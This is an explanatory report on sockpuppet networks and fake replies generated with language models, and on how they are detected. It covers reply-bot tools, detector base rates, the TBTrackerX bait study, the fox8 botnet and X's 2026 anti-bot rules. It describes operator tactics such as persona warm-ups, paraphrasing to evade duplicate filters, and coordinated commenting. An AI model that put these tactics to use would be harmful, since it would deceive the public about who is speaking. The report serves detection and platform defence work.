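# Fake replies and sockpuppet accounts written by language models, and how they are detected

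## What fake replies and sockpuppet accounts are

A fake reply is a public response to someone's post that seems to come from an independent person but serves whoever controls the account. The practice is older than social media, but it changed when language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, became able to write a fluent reply to almost any post for a fraction of a cent. Writing the replies is therefore no longer the main expense of pretending to be many people.

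In this report, a *reply* is any public response to a post, including what some sites call a comment. A *sockpuppet account* poses as an independent person while someone else controls it, often along with many others. According to IFTAS's *Sock Puppet*, a glossary entry for moderators of decentralised social networks, the usual aim is to create an illusion of consensus or popularity. The *operator* is the person or organisation that runs the fake accounts. A *social bot* is an account whose posting is wholly or largely automated.

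The word "bot" causes the most confusion. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, traced its use for web crawlers, chat programs, hijacked computers that send spam, and automated social media accounts, and found that researchers and lawmakers often meant different things by it. Estimates that bots produce more than half of web traffic, for instance, include crawlers and scrapers, which don't interact with anyone on a social network.

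An account is a sockpuppet if whoever controls it hides that they do, and a social bot if its posting is automated. An employee who manually posts as five invented citizens runs five sockpuppets and no bots. In *What is a Social Media Bot?*, Ng and Carley (2025) found a Twitter account named @CoronaUpdateBot that posted public health information without hiding what it was. They object to defining bots as malicious, since the same automation serves good and bad ends. An account that a language model runs under an invented name and biography is both a sockpuppet and a social bot.

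Sockpuppet accounts deceive people about who is speaking, but their posts need not be false, so fact-checking a reply will seldom reveal that it is fake. Facebook's *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) states that most of what coordinated campaigns share is not provably false and would be acceptable speech if real supporters posted it. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic Behavior*, accordingly targets networks of accounts under common control, whatever their content or ideology.

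Overdorf and Schwartz (2020), in *Thinking Taxonomically about Fake Accounts*, doubt that hidden control alone settles whether an account is fake. They imagine one person staging a debate between two accounts, and an audience that learns of the trick and decides that only the arguments matter. The example is persuasive because readers can judge a debate by its arguments. But replies that read "Massive!" show only how many people seem to agree, and that number is false if one person controls them all.

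### From typed by a person to posted by a program

Replies range from those a person types to those no person ever sees. In *The Comments Got Good. That's How I Knew*, Parfenov, a developer who blogs on the programmers' site dev.to, divides this range into five steps: a person types the reply; a person types it and runs a spell-check; a person writes a draft and asks a model to polish it; a person asks a model to write the whole comment; and a program posts on its own, and its owner never reads the thread. Parfenov labels the steps with numbers from 0 to 1 to indicate the degree of automation, but these numbers are not measurements.

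In July 2026, the platform X (formerly Twitter) removed 42,000 AI chatbot accounts in a campaign against automated replies, according to The News International's *X removes 42,000 AI chatbot accounts, wins praise from users* (2026). There is a market for software that posts such replies. Willison (2026), a developer and blogger, found that programs that answer strangers' tweets with bland commentary, often ending in a question, are called "reply guy tools".

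Few people object to someone typing their own opinion, and hardly anyone defends a program that impersonates a member of the public. People mostly disagree about the *AI-assisted reply*, which a real person posts after a model wrote or reworked it. Someone writing in a third language may have a model write every sentence of a reply and still hold every opinion in it. A marketer may use the same model in the same way to praise a product under a name that isn't theirs, and the two texts can be identical.

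Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race*, distinguish legitimate from fraudulent uses of language models by their purpose. They argue that a model that helps a citizen write to a legislator gives more people the kind of help the rich have always been able to hire, while a lobbyist who uses the model to pass off many letters as the views of separate individuals commits fraud. This is a reasonable moral distinction, but a reader who sees only the reply cannot apply it, because the text does not show the writer's purpose.

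When Parfenov looked up the people who had commented on one of his posts, he found an account named after a product and a two-week-old account that had already published five articles and promoted two tools. Others had real names and longer histories, but their comments followed the same pattern and also mentioned a start-up. He could not prove that any of them was a bot, and he suspected that some were real people running their comments through an AI assistant.

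Researchers have broadened their terms to cover accounts run partly by people and partly by software. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025), a literature review, uses *cyborg* for an account that a human sometimes operates and that at other times runs as a bot. *Social Bots* (2017) includes accounts that people partly control in its definition. Overdorf and Schwartz list "person versus program" among the field's false dichotomies and quote a 2020 Twitter statement that "the gradients in between are what matter". If one study counts AI-assisted replies as automated and another counts them as human, the two will report different numbers for the same thread.

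### What operators want

Some operators run fake accounts to make money from attention. In September 2026 X sued two users in the High Court in London, alleging that they ran a set of Bitcoin accounts as one operation to collect money from a programme that shared revenue with popular posters. *Elon Musk's X Sues Bitcoin Account Network* (Torpey, 2026) reports that X lists six accounts enrolled in the programme and three more that it says boosted them with likes, reposts and replies such as "Bullish" and "That's massive". X puts the payouts at no less than £207,384. At the time of the report no court had tested the allegations and neither defendant had filed a public defence. The alleged scheme does not require a language model, since short replies like these are easy to write by hand. They work because the platform counts engagement without judging its quality.

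Other accounts are used to sell products. The moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, announced in 2026 that they would ban new posts on peptides and hormone replacement therapy. Koebler (2026), in *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, reports that the moderators said companies in that trade had been covertly flooding the forum, mainly so that AI chatbots would pick up the posts and repeat them as advice. Reddit has since used its own language models to find brands that plant fake conversations, according to Vivek (2026), in *Reddit's AI is hunting brands that dress marketing slop up*. Scammers also use fake accounts. Gorwa and Guilbeault cite work from 2011 on accounts with fabricated identities that infiltrated groups of real users to spread malicious links.

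The remaining purpose is political. In October 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported that it had closed accounts belonging to an Iranian operation whose members posed as seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, mostly with small and midsize publications. They also used ChatGPT to produce batches of comments in English and Persian, which OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls "mass commenting". The comments attracted few likes, views or replies (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*), but one outlet that ran the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers. Four months earlier, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* had described a cluster of accounts, probably Chinese, that generated comments blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI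 can see how people use its own models, so its reports are good evidence of how these comments were produced but poor evidence of how many campaigns use other developers' models.

### From hand-run puppets to language models

Writers praised their own work under other names long before the internet. Surf Wiki's *Sock puppet account* mentions Walt Whitman and Anthony Burgess, who both reviewed their own books. Sockpuppetry later became a recognised offence on Wikipedia, which expects one account per editor. According to the marketing site PPC Land, the foundation behind Wikipedia disclosed in 2015 that Orangemoody, a paid-editing ring with hundreds of accounts, had extorted businesses by threatening to have their draft articles rejected unless they paid. Hired labour allowed the method to grow, though each reply still took a person time to write. Gorwa and Guilbeault describe workers on gig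 sites such as Fiverr who wrote fake product comments to order, and the Internet Research Agency near St Petersburg, which reportedly housed hundreds of paid bloggers posting pro-Russian material under invented profiles.

Scripts removed that cost. By 2009 researchers were describing programs that crawled the web for sites with open comment sections and posted the same messages to all of them. After Twitter opened its interface to outside software, automated accounts moved there too. Gorwa and Guilbeault date one of the first political uses to 2010, when a small network smeared a candidate in a Massachusetts special election. A year later in Russia, bots flooded the hashtags that activists were using. These programs drew on a fixed stock of messages, so a computer could easily detect them by listing every sentence that many accounts had posted. X still relies partly on repetition in its case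 against the Bitcoin accounts, which it says posted identical or nearly identical text within minutes of one another, and in one instance within 11 seconds.

A language model produces new wording every time, so searching for copied text is much less useful. It also removes the effort of writing, which Schneier and Sanders observe many institutions had relied on to keep volume down, though nobody had designed it as a limit. They give the example of *Clarkesworld*, a science fiction magazine that stopped accepting stories in 2023 because it was swamped with machine-written submissions. Social media was affected the same year, when researchers described fox8, a network of Twitter accounts that used ChatGPT. Other parts of these operations have changed less. OpenAI's investigators thought the Iranian operation, and a Russian one they exposed alongside it, closely resembled complex campaigns from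 before AI, with some of the work made easier.

### How a language model writes a reply

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or part of a word. After "Congratulations on the new" it might give "job" 40%, "role" 20% and "puppy" 3%. Software picks one, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the reply is complete. Because the choice is usually random, the same post can draw a different reply each time. The probabilities come from training on a very large amount of text, followed by further training that favours helpful and agreeable answers.

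To write a fake reply, a language model typically receives some instructions from the operator and the text of the post. Anything it uses about that particular post has to be in this input. If someone posts a photograph of a collapsed cake with the caption "Nailed it" and the operator's software passes on only the caption, the model will most likely reply with praise. Current models can read images and look things up, so such mistakes often happen because the software leaves out context. General knowledge from training helps a model with a famous quotation, but not with a joke that began in the same thread an hour ago.

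### Measuring a detector, and weighing a flag

A *detector* is a program that scores how likely it is that a machine wrote a text or runs an account. The user picks a cutoff, and the detector flags everything that scores above it. The *detection rate* is the share of machine-made items that the detector flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of human items that it flags wrongly. Lowering the cutoff raises both rates. The chance that a flagged item came from a machine depends on both rates and on the *base rate*, the share of all tested items that are machine-made.

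Take 1,000 replies, of which 100 are machine-written, and a detector with a detection rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-written | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human-written | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Of the 125 replies the detector flags, 80 (64%) are machine-written. The other 45 were written by people, even though the detector correctly classifies 95% of human replies. If only 1 reply in 100 is machine-written, the same detector flags 80 machine-written replies and 495 human ones out of 10,000, so only about 14% of its flags are correct.

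A general rule gives the same answers without a table:

odds after the evidence = odds before × how much likelier the evidence is from a machine than from a human

The flag appears on 80% of machine-written replies and 5% of human ones, so a machine-written reply is 16 times as likely to be flagged. If 10% of all replies are machine-written, the odds that a reply is machine-written are 1 to 9 before checking for the flag. Multiplying those odds by 16 gives 16 to 9 for a flagged reply, or a 64% chance that it is machine-written. For an unflagged reply, the odds are 20 to 855, or a chance of about 2%.

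The same calculation also applies to evidence that doesn't come from a program. A *tell* is a feature more common in machine-written replies than in human ones, and its weight is its frequency in machine replies divided by its frequency in human replies. If 30% of machine replies and 10% of human replies contain a certain phrase, its weight is 3, and finding it in the flagged reply raises the odds that a machine wrote the reply from 16:9 to 48:9, or 84%. Multiplying again is valid only if the tell and the flag are independent, both among machine replies and among human ones. Often they are not, because the detector may have been reacting to the same phrase, in which case the calculation counts one clue twice.

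The starting odds deserve as much scrutiny as the detector, because they vary with the subject and with the definition of a fake account. The program that Ng and Carley used to label accounts classed about 20% of users as bots on average across seven sets of Twitter data, and 43% around US elections. A text detector that reacts to model-written prose will also react to an honest person's reply that a model has polished, so its 16-to-1 evidence that a model was involved may be much weaker evidence that the account is fake.

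Researchers often summarize a detector's performance with one number, the *AUC* (area under the curve), which is the chance that it scores a random machine item above a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two machine replies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two human replies score 0.6 and 0.1, the machine reply scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The AUC doesn't depend on the cutoff or the base rate, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors but risky to rely on when using one. For example, a detector that scores every machine reply above 95% of human replies and below the other 5% has an AUC of 0.95, but it catches no machine replies at any cutoff that keeps the false-positive rate under 5%.

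## How a machine-written reply is produced

A program or a person chooses a post to answer and passes part of it to a language model. The model generates a reply, which a program or a person then publishes. Each of these steps can discard some of what the post's author said or meant.

### Choosing a post

Many operators find posts to reply to with a program that searches for keywords. TopAI.tools' *Best ReplyGuy Alternatives in 2026*, a page in a directory of AI products, describes ReplyGuy, a tool that tracks keywords across the web, picks recent posts that contain them and generates replies that mention the customer's product. A rival tool does the same in Reddit discussions. Other operators choose posts by author or popularity, because more people see a reply under a widely read post. On X, fake Elon Musk accounts and cryptocurrency spammers used to answer popular posts within seconds,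 according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

A keyword search finds every post that contains a word, whatever the author meant by it. "Shrooms" is slang for hallucinogenic mushrooms, but a search for it also finds posts about cooking. Some tools therefore add a model that screens posts by subject. The Chrome Web Store's *Reply Guy* (2026), the listing for a browser extension, advertises a filter that skips politics, crypto scams and adverts in favour of technology and start-ups. Such a filter would probably exclude the cooking posts, but it could easily let through a sarcastic post about a start-up along with the sincere ones.

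### What the model receives

A program that finds a post by searching its text can pass that text to a model with almost no extra work. Gathering the post's *context*, meaning everything beyond its words that a reader needs to understand it, takes more work. The program has to fetch any quoted post and each earlier message in a thread separately, and it usually has to turn a video into still images or a transcript. The author's history may run to thousands of posts, and a friend who has followed them for years will recognize a running joke that the latest post doesn't explain.

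Access is another obstacle. Outside software normally reads X through its API (application programming interface), the official channel for exchanging data with the site. X limits how many requests each program can send, and its developer guide lists a permanent ban as the penalty for copying pages from the site instead. Collecting a long thread also takes time, so an operator who wants to reply within seconds has little reason to do it. The simplest design gives the model only the post's text, and a post such as "He's done it again" doesn't contain enough context to show whether congratulations or sympathy would be appropriate.

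### What 10,000 replies cost

Providers charge for language models by the *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. A hundred tokens are roughly 75 English words. Leaving aside discounts for repeated input, the charge that OpenAI sets out comes to:

cost = replies × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

In October 2026, the price-comparison site CostBench (2026) listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. If the operator's instructions take up 250 tokens, the post being answered 50 and the reply 40, then 10,000 replies use 3 million input tokens and 400,000 output tokens. The input costs $0.30 and the output $0.20, for a total of $0.50, or 0.005 cents per reply. A person who spent 30 seconds on each reply would need about 83 hours to write them all.

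Adding context increases the number of input tokens. The table below assumes that an image counts as 1,000 tokens (providers count images differently), that each message or past post is 50 tokens long, and that the software turns a 30-second video into 30 still images.

| What the model receives | Input tokens per reply | Cost of 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and the text of the post | 300 | $0.50 |
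| The same, with one image | 1,300 | $1.50 |
| The same, with a thread of 40 messages | 2,300 | $2.50 |
| The same, with the author's last 100 posts | 5,300 | $5.50 |
| The same, with a 30-second video | 30,300 | $30.50 |

Including an image triples the token cost of a reply, and including a video multiplies it by 61. For a company that generates a million replies a month for its customers, video raises the cost from $50 to $3,050, which is a good reason to leave it out. For someone who runs a few accounts, even a reply with video costs less than a third of a cent, so the price of tokens can't be the only reason that software leaves out context. The formula doesn't include the work of fetching the material and writing code to handle it, or the delay this adds.

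The choice of model affects the cost as much as the choice of input. The text-only job costs $4.05 on GPT-5.4 mini, an older model that CostBench lists at $0.75 and $4.50 per million tokens. Providers also charge for the reasoning that some models generate before they answer. If GPT-6 Luna produced 500 tokens of reasoning for each reply, the cost of the text-only job would rise from $0.50 to $3.00, more than it costs to include an image.

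### Writing and publishing

When the model gets little information from a post, the most probable reply is often one that would suit many posts, such as praise, a restatement or a question. Willison complained about this kind of reply. The model has never used any product it recommends.

A person who checks each draft can still catch a mistake. The Reply Guy extension appears to keep its user involved, since it scans the posts on the user's screen and highlights the ones worth answering. It sends them to Google's Gemini model through the user's own account, and the user pays Google for the tokens. But approving 300 drafts at ten seconds each takes 50 minutes, which is enough time to read the drafts but not to watch the videos they respond to.

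ReplyGuy can also publish replies without human approval. Nobody then compares the reply with the post, and a software fault can expose text that was never meant for readers.

### Why people buy reply tools

TopAI.tools, a promotional directory, ranks 29 alternatives to ReplyGuy, 17 of them with a free plan, though these counts give only a rough idea of the market. The Reply Guy listing is aimed at founders, developers and people who want better engagement figures, and its pitch is "Stop writing 'Great post!' and start adding real value to the timeline." Some of these customers want attention for themselves, while others want *leads*, people who might buy something. For customers seeking leads, a reply that mentions a product serves as a disguised advert.

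Until January 2026, X also paid users for engagement such as replies, through the revenue-sharing programme at issue in its lawsuit against the Bitcoin accounts. PPC Land (2026) reports that Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said about half of reply spam came from people gaming the programme in groups on the messaging app Telegram. Bier didn't explain how X arrived at that share. X's *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026) announced that payouts would now depend on how often paying subscribers saw a user's posts in their Home feed.

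X closed the programme on 7 September. Its replacement pays only for original content, and The Next Web reports that applicants need a paid subscription, 500 verified followers and 500,000 views in the Home feed within 90 days. Views of replies don't count towards the 500,000, according to Okaz, a Saudi newspaper.

The same month it changed the payout formula, X cut off a group of apps that paid people to post. One of them, Kaito, shut down its reward scheme, and the price of its cryptocurrency token fell 20%, according to BeInCrypto.

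These changes ended X's payments for replies, but people could still make money by posting them. Half a year after X stopped paying, it removed the 42,000 accounts that had been automating replies with chatbots. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* quotes Bier as saying that most of them posted "thought-leadership slop" about AI to gain followers and then collect offers of paid promotion from AI companies. X had no part in those payments, so it could not stop them by changing its own formula. Bier also said that 99.99% of all spam on X is economically motivated. That figure is probably rhetorical, and it would leave almost no room for the political operations that OpenAI has described.

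### The TBTrackerX study

Platform and vendor reports show why people automate replies but give little detail about what the programs do. In *TBTrackerX*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Akhtar, Masood and colleagues used bait to study what they call "trigger bots", social bots that reply when a post contains a certain word.

From 1 to 30 March 2024 the researchers posted bait from one X account every 12 hours. Each post contained a single trigger word in a short sentence, such as "I need help with my metamask account" (MetaMask is a cryptocurrency wallet), and ended with a long number from a computer clock so that no two posts were identical. Of 30 trigger words taken from earlier studies and press reports, 19 still drew bots, and the researchers used 10. Twelve hours after each post they collected the replies, along with up to 100 recent replies by each account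 that had answered and lists of its followers and the accounts it followed.

They gathered 4,452 replies from 2,647 accounts and sorted them by purpose:

| Purpose | Trigger words | Accounts | Replies | Suspended by end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake technical support | metamask, trustwallet, hacked | 1,201 | 2,019 | 67% |
| Illicit products | IPTV, shrooms | 724 | 1,072 | 57% |
| False giveaways | cashapp, sugar daddy | 504 | 977 | 65% |
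| Freelance services | logo, graphic designer, essay | 247 | 384 | 13% |

The group totals add up to slightly more than 2,647, presumably because some accounts answered bait in more than one group. The researchers class the first three groups as malicious and the freelancers as benign, although some freelancers were offering to write other people's essays. At the end of 2024, nine months after the experiment, 640 malicious accounts were still active.

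Each post ends with a number that would puzzle anyone who read it, and one freelancer did ask about it. The fake-support replies that the paper reproduces ignore the number and send the poster to an email address. The researchers conclude that the bots respond to the keyword and disregard the rest of the post.

The researchers also tried to work out how the bots' software was built by posting in one language with a trigger word in another. The replies came in the language of the post. They infer that the software searches for the keyword, detects the post's language and then generates a reply in that language, usually with a contact detail. The separate language-detection step is a guess, because a multilingual model would normally reply in the post's language without it. There is better evidence that the software uses a template. In 1,031 of the 2,019 fake-support replies, the contact address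 was in brackets, as if the software had filled a slot.

To find out whether the bots copied one another, the researchers scored pairs of replies for shared words and for similar meaning. Up to 95% of the word scores were below 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match. They scored meaning with RoBERTa, a language model that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and about half of those scores fell between 0.95 and 0.97. Akhtar and colleagues interpreted this combination as systematic paraphrasing to get past filters for duplicate posts. But the freelancers' replies were about as similar in meaning as the scammers'. People who answer the same request for a logo will say much the same thing in different words, so the high scores alone are not evidence of evasion.

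The timing of replies varied with the type of scam. More than 75% of the giveaway accounts posted at least five replies in a row with gaps of 15 seconds or less, while more than 80% of the fake-support accounts left gaps of five minutes or longer. The researchers treat the bursts as a strong sign of automation and the long gaps as an attempt to look human. However, giveaway replies were often as short as "DM me", so a person could also paste them at that pace.

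The shared contact details are harder to explain innocently. In the fake-support group, 20 contact details each appeared in replies from at least ten accounts, while no two freelancers shared one. About half of the malicious accounts were created in the two months before the experiment.

None of this establishes that a language model wrote the replies. The researchers ran two OpenAI detectors from 2019, the era of GPT-2, a much earlier model. The detectors flagged 71% to 84% of the accounts in every group except the giveaways, where they flagged 19% and 23%. The researchers say only that the accounts "may be likely" to use a language model, and elsewhere mention machine translation and text-spinning programs as alternatives. They did not measure the detectors' false-positive rate on short posts, so the percentages can't be used to estimate how many accounts used a language model. The detectors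 also flagged more than 70% of the freelancers, whom the researchers otherwise regard as mostly real people. Either many freelancers used AI to write their pitches or the detectors were often wrong.

Akhtar and colleagues then tested 15 methods of classifying the accounts. They report *F1 scores*, which combine the share of flags that are correct with the share of targets found; a perfect score is 1. The best method, a standard machine-learning program called XGBoost, scored 0.88 at separating malicious accounts from benign ones and 0.92 at naming an account's group. It used the text of one reply along with profile details, device and contact method. Its score on the first task fell only to 0.85 without the text, but to 0.67 when the device and contact method were also removed.

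These scores come from a narrow task. Every account in the data had answered the bait, so the program learned to tell scammers from freelancers, and the data included almost no ordinary users. When trained only on giveaway accounts and freelancers, the program found just 24% of the fake-support accounts. Adding 1% of the fake-support accounts to the training data raised this to 73%. A platform that notices a new scam and labels a few examples could therefore catch most of the rest.

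### X's rules on automated replies in 2026

The bots in the study were active almost two years before X closed the main official route for unsolicited automated replies. Since 23 February 2026, a program has been able to reply through the API only if the post's author has mentioned its account or quoted one of its posts. X introduced the limit because spammers had widely used the reply function to push generated text into conversations, according to Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* (2026). The limit applies to self-serve customers but not to those on X's Enterprise plan, according to OpenTweet's *Fix* (2026), a help page from a company that sells posting software. It also affected ordinary business tools such as Ordinal, which schedules posts for companies and had to tell customers that it could no longer comment on most other accounts' posts.

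The API limit blocks only one way of publishing. In the TBTrackerX data, 70% of the malicious accounts' posts were labeled as coming from X's Android app and 28% from its iPhone app. The researchers suspect that these posts came from farms of real or simulated phones. If so, a limit on the API would not have stopped them.

X's *Automation rules* (updated April 2026) cover every method of posting and prohibit automated replies to posts found through keyword searches alone. A program may reply once per interaction to people who have asked for or clearly invited contact, and must give them an easy way to opt out. AI reply bots need X's written approval in advance, and using software to operate the website in place of a person can get an account permanently suspended. X's developer guide also requires automated accounts to carry a label and name their operator, and bars even approved bots from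 impersonating humans. A single openly labelled bot can therefore break X's rules by replying to strangers, even though it isn't part of the kind of network Meta's policy targets.

Bier summarised the policy in February by warning that X would probably suspend any account where no human is "tapping on the screen", Social Media Today reports. In April, he said X was suspending 208 bot accounts a minute, according to Social Media Today, which would be almost 300,000 a day. Bier also described one spammer who changed method 40 times in six months as X blocked each approach, and confirmed that X had just blocked others who were generating replies with Grok, X's own chatbot. At least one user said that X wrongly marked their account as spam during the July campaign and restored it about 12 hours after they asked for a review.

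X still supports some kinds of automation. In February, it announced new measures against AI bots while also promoting Grok as a way to write posts, as Social Media Today noted. In August, it began offering businesses an official way to run automated accounts that answer customers, according to *X launches API for business chatbot accounts* (Hutchinson, 2026).

Since October, X has asked the holders of suspected bot accounts to prove that they are human with a selfie video or their phone's face or fingerprint check. *X adds liveness check to counter bots* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X also plans to let people wave a hand at the camera instead. Such a check can catch an account that no person is watching, but someone who posts model-written replies by hand will pass it.

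## How fake accounts get an identity and work together

The selfie check that X introduced in October can confirm that a living person holds an account, but not that this person is the one the profile describes. Readers can't easily confirm this either. When they doubt a reply, they usually open the account and find a name, a photograph, a short biography, a joining date, some older posts and a follower count. These details present a *persona*, the invented identity given to an account, which includes its name, biography, opinions and writing style.

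### What makes an account look like a person

A name and a face are the easiest parts of a fake identity to create. In 2023 the operator of fox8, the ChatGPT-run Twitter network, took selfies from Instagram and other sites. Newer operators can generate faces instead. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a threat report from the maker of the Claude models, describes a network of more than 250 commenting accounts on X, many with AI-generated profile photos. Some operators make little effort to match an account's name to its language. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Chinese operation on TikTok in which an account with a Korean name commented in Urdu, and accounts with Thai and Hebrew names commented in English.

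An account's opinions and past are harder to keep consistent. A language model retains nothing about an account between replies, so the operator's software has to store the persona and send it to the model with every post. If the persona is one line, such as "nurse from Ohio, two children", the model will make up the rest each time, and the children may be toddlers in one reply and teenagers in another a few days later. Sending the account's last 100 posts as well would prevent most of these contradictions, for about 0.05 cents a reply at the prices given above.

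*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a history helps. Models imitated real Reddit and Telegram users from either a short description of the user or that description plus five of the user's earlier conversations on similar subjects. By the paper's measure, links made up 4.2% of the real messages, compared with 0.3% of the imitations written without the earlier conversations and 0.9% of those written with them. People bring in things they have seen elsewhere, while a model that receives only text from the conversation has little outside material to use.

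A posting history also takes time, because the social network dates every post. Anthropic found a commercial platform aimed at Malaysian voters that managed about a thousand fake X accounts and put each through a "warm-up", a period of ordinary-looking activity before its first use. OpenAI found a work report in which the operators of the 2026 campaign about data centres and electricity bills recommended a similar approach for Facebook, using trustworthy, everyday personas that would first post about lifestyle and current affairs. The operators also posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors.

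Account creation dates can reveal a coordinated group. Most of the 250 commenting accounts that Anthropic described were created in June and July 2025, around the time the operators set up the websites those accounts promoted. But most fox8 accounts were more than seven years old, and nobody has established how their operator got them.

An operator can write a biography but can't write followers, which have to come from other accounts. The cheapest supply is the operator's own.

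### What a group of accounts adds

Fifty recommendations for a dentist are good evidence about the dentist if they come from fifty independent strangers, but they amount to one opinion if a single person, possibly the dentist, posted them all from different accounts.

The TikTok operation with the mismatched names, which OpenAI called "Sneer Review", also posted on X. One of its accounts, often apparently created for the purpose, would post a comment, and a series of its other accounts would reply. In one case the operators posted a video falsely accusing Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist, of appearing in a pornographic film. OpenAI counted 220 comments that they had generated for the video with ChatGPT, while the video displayed 199. The operators therefore probably invented most of the people who appeared to be discussing the accusation.

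The accounts in a group don't have to agree with each other. When the US government closed USAID, its foreign aid agency, the same operators generated comments both praising and condemning the closure. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but disagreement makes a comment section look busier than agreement does.

Larger groups of fake accounts divide the work. The 250 commenting accounts in Anthropic's report supported about 70 invented news websites, each with an X account in its name. Anthropic traced them all to a French advertising agency that changed its politics, apparently to suit whoever was paying. A model can also help coordinate the accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes an influence-for-hire firm that used Claude to decide when its accounts would comment on, like or share real users' posts.

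Groups that cooperate leave traces that a lone account does not. For example, on 11 September 2025 the websites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Researchers have built methods that use such traces to find groups, and fox8 shows why these methods are needed.

### fox8, the network that posted its own refusals

In 2023, when a request broke OpenAI's rules, ChatGPT gave a stock refusal that typically contained the words "as an AI language model". A program that automatically posted ChatGPT's replies would post these refusals too. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) followed an idea from two Twitter users who had noticed such tweets. They searched for the phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts.

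The phrase alone was weak evidence, because when the researchers checked 100 of the accounts by hand, they judged that 76 probably belonged to people quoting or sharing something ChatGPT had written. Among the rest, they noticed accounts that kept linking to the same three websites: fox8.news (unrelated to the real broadcaster's fox8.com), cryptnomics.org and globaleconomics.news. The sites posed as news outlets, took all their articles from publications such as *Forbes* and urged visitors to install suspicious software. All three were registered on 8 and 9 February 2023 and shared an IP address. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 linked to at least one of the sites, and these became known as the fox8 botnet. The count leaves out any account in the network that never posted the phrase.

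Individually, the accounts were convincing. They averaged 74 followers and 150 tweets, and their biographies often mentioned cryptocurrency. They posted a plausible mix of original tweets, replies and reposts. Botometer, a program that scored Twitter accounts on more than a thousand features, rated nearly all of the accounts as human.

As a group, the accounts looked much stranger. Each had, on average, about 14 followers from inside the network, nearly a fifth of its total. These counts were unusually similar across accounts, whereas among real users a few people normally have very many followers and most have few. The chance that one fox8 account had replied to any given other was 0.2%, compared with 0.016% among the other accounts that had posted the phrase. That comparison group doesn't represent Twitter as a whole, but it was mostly people who had been talking about AI, so a shared interest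 alone doesn't explain so many replies.

The refusals also revealed some of what the operator had asked for. Of 1,205 tweets that revealed a language model had written them, 81% came from requests for harmful or hateful content. Yang and Menczer warn that this overstates the share of such requests, since harmless ones seldom trigger a refusal. Another 12% came from requests the model could not carry out. One account apologised that it could not "browse Twitter and access specific tweets to provide replies". The software had apparently asked for a reply to a tweet without including the tweet.

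The paper appeared as a preprint in July 2023 and was published in 2024. It anticipated that later operators would stop making this mistake, and the search is now of historical interest. The accounts are still used as a test set for detectors.

### Simulated accounts compared with real ones

One careless operator's network can't show how model-run accounts generally differ from others. For *Are LLM-Powered Social Media Bots Realistic?*, Ng and Carley (2025) built their own network. They wrote 169 characters by hand for an invented quarrel over a songwriting contest, giving each a community, an opinion of the winner, talking points and a set number of posts and interactions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini expanded these to 45,745 characters and wrote 77,037 tweets for them. A simulation program decided who interacted with whom, mostly linking characters who shared a community or a message. The researchers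 compared the result with averages from about 200 million real X users, whom they had sorted into bots and humans.

| Average per post | Simulated accounts | Real bots | Real humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | 1.38 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Words with positive sentiment | 0.003 | 2.88 | 3.10 |
| Words with negative sentiment | 0.01 | 1.56 | 1.59 |
| Abusive words | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
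| Hashtags | 1.93 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Mentions of other users | 0.83 | 1.18 | 1.10 |

Real bots and real humans have similar figures on every line, and the simulated accounts differ from both. The simulated accounts referred to themselves about twice as often, used almost four times as many hashtags, and wrote in simpler language. Ng and Carley attribute the lack of abuse to the model's safety training and suggest that their own instructions may have caused the extra hashtags. The figure for positive words, three in every thousand posts, is hard to believe for a conversation that included a singer's fans, so the way the software counted may explain part of the gap.

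The shape of the network differed too. The simulated accounts formed separate star-shaped clusters, which resembled the contacts around a real bot more than the overlapping contacts around a real person. The researchers then let some characters interact with a community's leader or a random stranger, which made the network look more realistic. But the average simulated account still scored only 0.000001 for its connections, against 0.15 for real bots and 0.16 for humans. Such measures usually give the share of possible links that exist, which shrinks as a network grows, so a difference in size could also explain some of this gap.

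Most of these contrasts result from the researchers' choices. When they gave the model fuller instructions, reading difficulty and abuse came close to real levels, although emotional words stayed well below half the real level. The table therefore describes how one 2025 model wrote when given a persona with little detail, and its figures are not permanent signs of a fake account. Ng and Carley also suggest that such neutral posts would spread badly, because emotional posts are the ones people share. Real operators' posts have often spread badly even when they were not neutral.

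### "High Five": thousands of comments and almost no response

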